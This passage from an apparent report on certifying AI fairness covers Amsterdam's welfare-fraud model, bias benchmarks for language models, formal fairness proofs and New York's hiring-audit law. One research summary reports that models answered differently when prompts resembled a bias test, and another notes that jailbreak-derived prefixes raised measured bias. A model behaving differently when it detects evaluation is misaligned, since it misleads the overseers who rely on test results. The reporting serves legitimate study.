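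Unusually, the city tested its caseworkers too. They were biased the other way, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

The data scientists then reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had needed investigating, and more weight to those in which they had not. They did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. The retrained model had almost the same false positive share for both groups. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

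The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop. The council argued that an experiment affecting people's fundamental rights was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Yet the retrained model would probably have passed if a certifier had tested it for bias by nationality using the city's metric.

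In 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The model flagged more applications than the caseworkers had, and was no better than they were at finding the applications that deserved to be flagged. Some of the team wanted another year to improve it. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

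Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of investigations to a cut-off score that was too low and that the city could have raised, but finds the new bias harder to explain. Some of that bias may be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 15% of them, a rate 22% higher for women would be just within the range expected by chance.

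The mix of cases probably mattered as well. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city's metric, the false positive share, depends on this mix because it equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of people who need no investigation. The original model had a false positive rate of 43.9% for non-Dutch applicants and 25.9% for Dutch ones. Its false positive shares were 17.7% and 13.7%, so the non-Dutch share was about 30% higher. If only 7% of each group had needed investigating, the same error rates would have produced shares of 41% and 24%, making the non-Dutch share 70% higher. A gap measured on one mix of cases may therefore be quite different on another, though this does not explain why the bias changed direction.

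No test before the pilot could have established how the model would treat the following year's applicants. The pilot was the better test and exposed the problem, but by then the model was screening every incoming application, and a flag could have real consequences for the applicant. The remedy for this kind of fault is therefore to keep testing after approval and to withdraw the approval if the results change. The public record must also show the withdrawal. Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, marks the model as out of use but, as last edited in September 2025, still reports that the bias analysis found more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics.

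Dropping the model did not make Amsterdam's process fair either. The city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked the reporters why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. A certificate that listed the caseworkers' results next to the model's would at least let readers compare the two.

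### People the test leaves out

Amsterdam had the information to check whether its model treated parents differently, but never did. Lighthouse Reports checked and found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people even before the reweighting, and that the reweighting widened the gap. Other testers want to run such checks but have no data.

In the pymetrics records, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers could stop the vendor from asking. Bommasani and colleagues could therefore test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. They expect their figures understate the problem, since they missed affected people and positions.

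Missing answers can also distort the metric if people who disclose their ethnic origin fare differently from people who don't. Suppose a tool recommends half of group A, whether or not they disclose. In group B, it recommends 20 of the 40 people who disclose and 15 of the 60 who don't. The certifier can count only the people who disclose, so it finds a selection rate of 50% in both groups and reports an impact ratio of 1.0. The true selection rate for B is 35%, which makes the true ratio 0.7.

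A larger sample with the same gaps would not help. The certifier needs a better way to learn who belongs to which group, such as recruiting volunteers, but European privacy law limits the options. Amsterdam and the journalists found a partial solution. The city could not legally hand over individual records, so the journalists wrote the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The arrangement was slow, the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but outsiders still learned far more than they usually do.

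Those totals covered one characteristic at a time. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model corrected for nationality might still discriminate against women with a migration background. The arithmetic allows this easily:

| Recommended | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| Group B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 50% |
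| Both groups | 50% | 50% | |

This tool passes a test for sex and a test for ethnic origin with perfect ratios of 1.0, but it selects women from group A and men from group B only two thirds as often as men from A and women from B.

Testing combinations of characteristics would catch that case, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and a question about disability make 80. An average pymetrics position received 2,404 applications, or about 30 per combination, and only about 12 of those 30 applicants would have stated their race. In practice, many combinations would have almost nobody in them. A certifier can choose a few combinations in advance, based on past complaints or known discrimination, and collect enough data for those. De Zwart's objection goes further, since one could always add another characteristic, such as the postcode where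 a migrant woman lives, and no sample is large enough to answer that completely.

### Chatbots and agents

The tools described so far each do one job, so a tester can at least try them on a sample of that work. But people ask a chatbot to rank CVs, write bedtime stories and advise them on a salary, and nobody can list all its uses beforehand. Developers usually test for bias with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. A certifier could rely on benchmarks only if a good score predicted fair behaviour in uses they don't cover.

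Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared seven models' scores on three standard tests for stereotypes about gender and jobs with the same models' behavior in three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, inventing profiles of typical users, and composing exercises for people learning English. One of the standard tests gives a model a sentence in which a physician hires a secretary "because he was overwhelmed with clients", and compares the model's answers about who "he" is with its answers when the pronoun is "she". Picking the least biased model by the standard tests was no better than picking at random. Results on the realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with one another, so a model that did well on stories might do badly on exercises. Seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and all of them are now old.

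Newer research on hiring supports the same conclusion. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave leading models of that year CVs that differed only in signs of race and gender, and told them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in this simple set-up. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications and did not reveal the bias.

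These models have since been replaced, but instructions remain a weak safeguard against bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), researchers gave five models CVs in a Japanese corporate setting and told them to ignore gender. All five still favoured women. Removing the candidates' names almost eliminated the effect.

Other details in a CV can also lead to bias. Karvonen and Marks got biased results from CVs without names by adding membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college or a mostly White university. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports bias from subtle cultural markers in anonymised CVs in Singapore. A certifier who deleted the names and repeated the test could miss both kinds of bias.

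A model may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that when a prompt resembled a familiar bias evaluation, models tended to write "he" less often and the neutral "they" more often. The researchers call this initial evidence, and it concerns pronouns, not decisions about people. If the pattern is general, the most widely used benchmarks will be the least informative. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, found that many popular test sets are also unbalanced in ways that can distort the results.

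Better tests would help up to a point. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to automatically generate realistic questions, which people then check. These questions cover a wider range of situations than multiple-choice items. For a single use such as screening CVs, a certifier could test the exact model with the employer's own prompt, job description and company text. Even the hiring experiments only simulate an employer, and they do not follow anyone to a real interview.

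Changing a model's internal activity may be more dependable than instructing it. Karvonen and Marks found the pattern of activity that distinguishes, for example, male from female candidates, and shifted it to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. Gaps between groups fell below 2.5% in every scenario they tried, including ones unlike the examples they had used to find the pattern. A certifier would need access to the model's internals to check such a change, and companies that sell closed models rarely give it.

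Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, are harder to test than chatbots. A recruiting agent might decide whom to search for, whom to write to first and whose reply to follow up, so a candidate can lose out before the agent makes any recommendation that a test could count. *Small Changes, Big Impact* cites 2025 research in which agents revealed bias through their decisions rather than their words, and more advanced models sometimes had more of this hidden bias. A tester would have to log how the agent treats matched candidates at every step.

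Leaving the final decision to a person does not solve this. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI that preferred some races to others. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

No set of questions can support a certificate that a chatbot or agent is fair in general. A certificate for one use is more realistic, if it specifies the model version, the prompt and the tools the system can use. It would have to lapse when any of these changed, so an employer who rewrote the prompt would need a new test before using the system to screen anyone.

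## What a mathematical proof of fairness can show

An auditor who tests a tool on a sample learns how it treated that sample. Computer scientists have tried to prove statements about everyone the tool could assess, and they also call such a proof a certificate. A certificate in the ISO and IEC sense gets its value from the independence of the body that issued it. The tool's own provider can write a proof without making it less trustworthy, because other people can check it.

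A proof of fairness has to start from a definition of fairness. For a population exactly like the 200 applicants in the hiring example, one proof could show that the tool satisfies equalised odds, and another could show that it fails the four-fifths rule. Neither proof could show which requirement a hiring tool ought to meet.

| Kind of proof | What someone must supply besides the metric | What it guarantees |
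|---|---|---|
| Statistical bound | A random sample of the population | The true gap is below some figure, with a small stated chance of error |
| Individual fairness | A rule for which people count as alike | No permitted change to a person's details changes the decision |
| Fixed population | A mathematical description of the population | The groups' results meet the limit in that population |
| Changing population | A description, and a limit on how far it may change | The error rate stays below some figure in every population the proof covers |

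### Error bounds from a sample

The simplest of these certificates uses Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963. If a tester draws n people at random from a group, the chance that the measured selection rate is wrong by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). To be 95% confident about two groups together, the tester allows a 2.5% chance of error for each. Solving for t gives:

t = √( ln 80 / 2n )

With 1,000 people in each group, t is 0.047, so both measured rates are within about 4.7 percentage points of the true rates. The two errors may go in opposite directions, so the measured gap between the groups could be off by up to about 9.4 percentage points.

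| People tested in each group | Margin on each rate | Margin on the gap | What a measured gap of 2 points guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.8 points | 29.6 points | True gap below 31.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 9.4 points | True gap below 11.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points | True gap below 5.0 points |

The inequality holds for any model and any selection rate, but this generality makes its margin wide. The hiring tool's selection rates differ by 21 points, but with 100 applicants per group the margin is about 30 points, so the bound cannot establish that a gap exists. A conventional 95% interval, which relies on an approximation, runs from about 8 to 34 points. The margin is wider for true positive rates because they are calculated from only the qualified applicants, 50 in one group and 20 in the other. The tool's measured gap of zero therefore guarantees only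 that the true gap is below 54 points.

Testing more people from the larger group does not help much. With 10,000 people from A and 100 from B, the margin on the gap is still about 16 points. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) proposes counting the minimum number of people needed from each group, rather than the total. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) gives formulas for calculating sample sizes before an audit starts, and observes that most work on audits overlooks the statistics.

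The guarantee also assumes that the provider fixed the model before the tester drew the sample. If a provider tries 1,000 models on the same people and submits the best one, its result will be partly due to chance. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) accounts for this by proving a bound that holds for every candidate model at once. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 people per group, the margin on the gap rises from 9.4 to 15 points.

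### Proofs about individual applicants

A proof of individual fairness shows that no permitted change to an application, such as altering the applicant's sex, would change the decision. It covers all possible applications, not just a sample. There are far too many to try one by one, so verification software works with whole ranges of them.

Suppose a tool adds 3 points to men's test marks and recommends everyone whose score reaches 60. The software takes all marks from 50 to 70 together and calculates that the scores lie between 50 and 73. Some of these scores pass and some fail, so it splits the range. For marks of 60 and above, even the lowest score passes, so sex makes no difference. For marks from 50 to 55, even the highest score, 58, fails. By splitting further, the software proves that everyone with a mark below 57 fails, and that from 57 to just below 60 the tool recommends men and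 rejects women with the same mark.

For a neural network, the software has to carry the ranges through every layer of the calculation. The ranges usually become looser along the way, and large networks can need an enormous number of splits.

*FairQuant* (2024) describes a tool that covers all possible inputs to a system and reports what percentage it could prove fair or unfair. In the example, the system is unfair for 15% of the possible marks between 50 and 70. The share of applicants treated unfairly could be higher: if 40% of them scored between 57 and 60, where the system is unfair, it would treat 40% of all applicants unfairly. Verification also doesn't fix the unfairness it finds, as *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out. That paper instead describes a way of training networks that produces certified individual fairness.

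*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) points out that a developer can trivially satisfy this kind of requirement by withholding the protected characteristic from the model. Paired tests have the same loophole.

A stricter rule lets other details vary as well. In *FairProof*, Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) calculate a radius, which is how far a person's unprotected details can change, under any value of the protected characteristic, before the decision flips. In the example, decisions flip at a mark of 60 for women and 57 for men. A woman with a mark of 65 has a radius of 5, because the certificate uses the smaller distance. A woman with a mark of 58 has a radius of zero, because a man with the same mark would get a different decision.

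A tool that rejected everybody would have an unlimited radius, even though a larger radius is meant to indicate a fairer model. The radius also depends on the choice of distance measure. Yadav and colleagues rescale the features and give all the unprotected ones equal weight. In a hiring tool, that would make a change of postcode count as much as a comparable change in work experience. They leave the choice of any better measure to an expert in the task, much as Dwork and colleagues left it to a regulator.

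### Proofs about a population

Engineers already prove facts about programs, for example that a program will never divide by zero. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2016) applied the same approach to fairness, relative to a "model of the population". A proof about selection rates needs such a model because the rates depend on how common each kind of applicant is.

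*Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) presents the resulting tool, FairSquare. It divides the possible applicants into boxes, finds boxes in which every applicant gets the same decision, and adds up the share of each group in those boxes. Suppose it has proved that the program recommends at least 40% of group B and rejects at least 50%, with the other 10% undecided. B's selection rate is then between 40% and 50%. If A's is between 50% and 55%, the impact ratio is between 0.73 and 1.00, so it may or may not reach 0.8. After more splitting, the ranges might narrow to 44–46% for B and 52–53% for A. The ratio would then be at least 0.83, which proves that it reaches 0.8.

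The newer method from Boetius and colleagues splits the boxes and calculates the ranges faster than FairSquare did, and it solves in less than a minute cases that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. Its answers are certain, given the population. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that methods capable of producing such certificates typically face size limits.

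*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) presents a method that gives up certainty for speed. Its tool, VeriFair, draws simulated applicants from the population model and applies statistical bounds to the results. Simulating an applicant takes very little computation, so the tool can draw enough of them to make the chance of a wrong answer negligible.

But somebody has to build the population model from data about real people. If the description of group B comes from 100 past applicants, it includes all the sampling error in those records, and the software then proves an exact result about a population that may not match the real one.

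Applicants also change from year to year. In *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2022) calculate a ceiling on a model's error rate for populations within a set distance of its training data. This distance runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with nothing in common. The ceiling covers only populations in which the groups have equal base rates, which they chose because demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold there. They also prove that a ceiling on errors among the qualified and unqualified members of every group limits the gaps on both metrics.

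The hiring tool misjudges 13.5% of its applicants, and the base rates of the two groups are 50% and 20%. If we treat these applicants as the training data and ignore sampling error, the nearest population with equal base rates is at a distance of about 0.11, so there is nothing to certify within a smaller distance. Suppose the distance limit is 0.20 and only the proportions of the groups and of qualified people can change. In the worst case, about 58% of each group is qualified and the tool's error rate is 15.8%. This is a useful check on whether the tool depends on the present mix of applicants, but the employer's real applicants do not have equal base rates and may never have them.

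In experiments on six datasets, Kang and colleagues compared their ceilings with the results for 30,000 simulated populations. The ceilings were close to the worst results when only the proportions changed. They were looser when the people within each group changed too, for example if next year's applicants had different schooling or work histories. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, but the calculation uses only statistics about a model's errors, so it would be no slower for a large one.

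### Proofs that keep the model secret

An outsider normally needs a model's parameters to check a proof about its inner workings, and companies are reluctant to hand them over. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In FairProof, a bank first publishes a commitment to its model, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the model's parameters. The bank cannot later match this string to different parameters. A loan applicant submits her details and receives the decision, her fairness radius and a proof. Her computer uses the proof to check that the committed model produced the decision and that the radius is not overstated. The bank therefore cannot use a fair model for some customers and a different one for others.

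On German credit data, each proof took about 1.17 minutes to generate and was 43.5 kilobytes, but the networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of at most eight neurons each. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) have since generated proofs for networks with 2.9 million parameters. Each proof took four to six minutes to generate and 10 to 14 seconds to check.

Those large networks recognise handwritten digits, and the proofs show that small changes to an image do not change the answer. This is the same mathematical property as the fairness radius, so the method should work for fairness too. But the only fairness test was a single run on one of FairProof's small networks, which took 35 seconds, about half as long as FairProof. The timings also come from versions of the cryptographic components without zero-knowledge protection. Zhong and colleagues expect that adding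 it would increase the time only modestly. Their method can also fail to find a proof for a model that has the property, so a certifier could not treat a failed attempt as evidence of unfairness.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, proved a statement about group fairness for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They used only the model's parameters and summary figures about the population, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes, so they did not have to run the model on thousands of people. But for one smaller network, whose measured gap in selection rates was 0.138, they proved only that the gap was at most 98.37. This guarantees nothing, because a gap in selection rates cannot exceed 1.

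Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the figure as a relative score for models of the same design, since it fell as the measured gaps fell. Comparisons between different designs and datasets are badly misleading, because a network for German credit data with a gap of only 0.014 scored 301. Even within one design, a certifier would rely on a pattern observed in a few experiments. The cryptography would prove only that the provider had calculated the score correctly.

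Running the model on real records gives a more useful result. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for American bank supervision, does this with mortgage applications from 2022. It covers 32,768 records in 32 proofs, each taking less than four seconds. The proven gap in selection rates was within 0.29 percentage points of the true gap in the full test set. The sampling procedure is meant to stop the bank from picking favourable records.

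Proofs of this kind could help with the privacy problem in European law. Even if other parties are not allowed to see the ethnic data that a provider uses to detect bias, a certifier could check the provider's arithmetic without it. But a provider could commit to invented records and prove a correct result about them, so someone independent would still have to confirm where the data came from and what "qualified" meant when the provider recorded it.

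### Certified bounds for language models

Exact methods do not yet work for large language models. They need access to the parameters, and their results for models of this size are too imprecise to be useful. Certificates for chatbots therefore rely on sampling instead. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, all now old, with pairs of prompts that differed only in the group they mentioned. In one set, the model completed a sentence about a man or a woman in some profession. The researchers added the same randomly generated text before both prompts, and software judged whether the two answers together showed bias.

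Each certificate used 50 such pairs and took one or two minutes. Chaudhary and colleagues then calculated a 95% confidence range for the probability of an unbiased pair of answers, using the Clopper-Pearson method, which is designed for counts of successes and failures. If all 50 pairs are unbiased, the lower limit of that range is 93%, so the system could still give biased answers in 7% of cases. Hoeffding's inequality would give a lower limit of only 81%. Reaching a lower limit of 99% with Clopper-Pearson would take about 370 pairs, all unbiased.

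The results depended heavily on the choice of added text. With random strings, all nine models did well on the profession prompts. With text adapted from known tricks for getting round safety training, the average range for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model was 22% to 42%, although the same model had shown no bias without added text. A provider could publish only the certificate for random strings, and every figure in it would be correct.

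The certificates also depend on the software that detects bias. For the profession prompts, its results matched human judgments in only 76% of cases, and the confidence range does not account for the software's errors. Some models did well partly because the software counted their refusals to answer as unbiased.

*Lumos* (2025) sets out the same sampling procedure for language model systems in general. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) examines rare bad outcomes. In one of its experiments, no harmful answers turned up, so the Clopper-Pearson method could establish only that the harmful share was at least zero. An auditor who suspected rare bias might likewise draw hundreds of answers and still be unable to prove that it existed.

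If a model only decides whom to interview, a certifier can compare its decisions directly, without software to judge bias. Suppose the certifier drew 370 CVs at random from an employer's applications, and the model made the same decision on each under a man's name and a woman's name. The certificate could then guarantee, with 95% confidence, that changing the name in this way alters no more than 1% of the model's decisions on such CVs. It would not cover the effect of listing a women's college or a career break unless the certifier had varied those too.

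## Whether audits and marks change what companies do

A test of a hiring tool helps applicants only if a company replaces the tool, or uses it differently, because of the result. The best evidence on whether companies do this comes from New York City, which in July 2023 became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers there must have an outside auditor test their tools and publish the results, though the audits don't lead to a certificate or seal.

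### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people for jobs in the city. It places no duties on the vendors that build the tools, since many operate outside the city's jurisdiction.

A tool is covered only if it replaces or substantially assists human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives the score 40% of the weight and a CV review and an interview 30% each, so it must have the tool audited. The other weighs all three equally, so it needs no audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool is covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge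 that decision.

Once a year, an independent auditor calculates the impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate) for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool, or face penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

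This law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might sue under other discrimination laws. The city relied on publicity instead, expecting applicants to avoid employers with bad figures and employers to demand fairer software.

### Few audits and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers in October and November 2023 and look for audit results from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

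The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check such answers, so they cannot tell from a missing audit whether an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Their sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so practice may differ in lower-paid work.

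In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues described a longer search with broadly similar results. By November 2024, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit report.

New York City did little to find employers that were breaking its AI hiring law. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller called enforcement by the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the agency had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The agency had received only two complaints, and the city correctly routed only three of 12 test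 calls. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers follow the law, because applicants who never hear about a tool have no reason to complain.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published their study in June 2025, but enforcement may now get tougher. The agency promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their post appeared on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. In 2026, the agency also got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises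 companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

Some employers changed how they hire in response to the law, even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers that avoided the tools altogether, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. These changes did not necessarily make hiring fairer, because the recruiters who take over may be just as biased, and nobody has to audit them.

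### What stronger enforcement would not fix

Even if the city found every covered tool and fined every employer that failed to publish, readers of the reports would learn little about how a particular employer's tool treats its applicants. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers, which can hide gaps at any one of them, and readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

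The rules allow audits to use test data if there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did so. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, a method that will show almost no bias in any tool if enough scores are generated. They also found test data elsewhere that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

The calculation for tools that produce scores is weak in a different way, because it compares groups at the median, while an employer may interview only the top tenth of applicants. If 55% of group A and 45% of group B score above the median, the published ratio is 0.82. If the groups are also the same size and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, the top tenth would include about 12% of A and 8% of B, a ratio of 0.64.

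In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios between groups' selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and 30 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 in 130 and the ratio 0.69. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.15. On deliberately extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check might really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as everyone else, 28% might be below 0.8.

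The published results look good or bad depending on whether one counts ratios or audits. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference is that an audit may compare a dozen or more groups and needs only one low ratio to count towards the 53%. With small groups, some low ratios will occur by chance. All the low ratios in the larger collection appeared in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so an audit of sex alone would have missed them.

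More inspectors could get more reports published, but the city would have to rewrite its rules to change what the reports measure.

### Auditors and their clients

The law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but the employer, or sometimes the vendor, chooses and pays the auditor. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. Many had audited companies with which they already had a relationship. Interviewees also reported that some employers had carried out early audits in-house because they considered another department independent.

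Several interviewees sold their clients other services, such as help preparing for the audit or advice on reducing bias. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, and some interviewees thought bias auditors should be similarly independent of their clients. Others said working closely with a client got them better data. Vendors often hold the records an auditor needs, and one auditor described having to be aggressive with them to get access.

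The rules give auditors wide discretion. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that an auditor may exclude periods from the data as long as the report discloses it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no records of applicants' gender and assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the split in the US population. The city forbids auditors to guess at demographic data, but interviewees said the practice continued. These examples don't show that auditors commonly falsify results for the companies that pay them, and there is stronger evidence that companies withhold bad results.

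The best-known company-paid audit predates the New York law. Pymetrics, the vendor whose hiring games later failed the four-fifths rule at many individual positions, paid researchers at Northeastern University to examine its software. The company said it tested each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it. The researchers checked whether the code did this correctly and whether the safeguards had loopholes, and found that the process worked as described. They did not set out to establish whether people who do well in the games do well on the job.

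People who doubt the audit's independence can point to its authors as well as its funding. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists eight authors for the published audit paper, and four of them worked for pymetrics, including its co-founder Frida Polli. However, the researchers saw source code that outsiders almost never see, and they published their methods. Later data from Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the audit's scope mattered more than who paid for it, since the process could work as described and still produce the failures they found.

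### What labels do to trust

Few applicants will read a table of impact ratios. None of the reports in the students' search explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. A label is much easier to understand, and there is reasonably good evidence that labels change how people feel about an AI system.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, representative of the population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (hiring, loans or medical diagnosis) and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss mark with 35 criteria, and rated the same uses again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

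| Average rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The gains are moderate, and the study's design may exaggerate them. The same people gave both ratings within a few minutes, after an introduction to the label, and no comparison group rated the AI twice without seeing the label. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. The systems were also hypothetical, so nobody risked a job or a loan by trusting them.

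The fairness part of the label caused the most confusion. In separate interviews, 11 of 12 people said the security criteria covered what they had expected, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". This category includes equal treatment of users and a ban on price discrimination based on their data. One interviewee asked what "fair" meant and called such terms subjective. People may therefore trust a hiring tool more because of a promise they have misunderstood.

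Other studies find that labels affect trust, though not always. The psychologist Christina Pfeuffer showed participants imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels for trustworthiness. Better ratings made participants trust the products more and value them at a higher price. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) calls the wider evidence mixed and describes a theory that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems, because people have already made up their minds about very good and very bad ones.

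### Whether trust seals went to trustworthy companies

In all these experiments, the label would have raised trust by the same amount if the system behind it had been unfair. The clearest test of whether real seals go to better companies comes from the early web. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared popular websites that held a privacy seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine with sites that did not. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically, signed up for emails and installed their downloads. SiteAdvisor marked sites down for heavy junk mail, unwanted advertising software and similar problems.

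| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. But 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A company with something to hide has more to gain from a seal, and a certifier that checks little won't keep it out. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and collected fees from the sites it certified.

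The difference remained when Edelman took account of sites' popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail more of the tests. But TRUSTe mostly certified that a site disclosed its use of personal data and kept to its own policy, which SiteAdvisor did not measure. A site could flood people with email and still deserve the seal by TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. The good result for BBBOnLine, which checked applicants more closely, rests on three bad sites and could be chance. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, he estimated that those with its seal were more likely to be bad, though the difference was not significant.

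TRUSTe (2006) answered an earlier version of the study on its blog, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also said that, of four bad sites Edelman had named, two were no longer in the programme and a third had appeared on TRUSTe's list by mistake. A TRUSTe representative added that some companies had left the programme because Edelman pointed them out, which suggests that outside scrutiny worked better than the certifier's own monitoring. Edelman cites a TRUSTe fact sheet that recorded only two revoked certificates in ten years.

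BBBOnLine, the stricter seal, reported only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. An AI certifier could also have to choose between careful checks and a large membership. No comparable counts of members, refusals or withdrawals appear to be public for IEEE CertifAIEd or the other AI ethics marks, so buyers cannot tell whether an unfair tool has ever failed to get a mark.

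### Fairwashing

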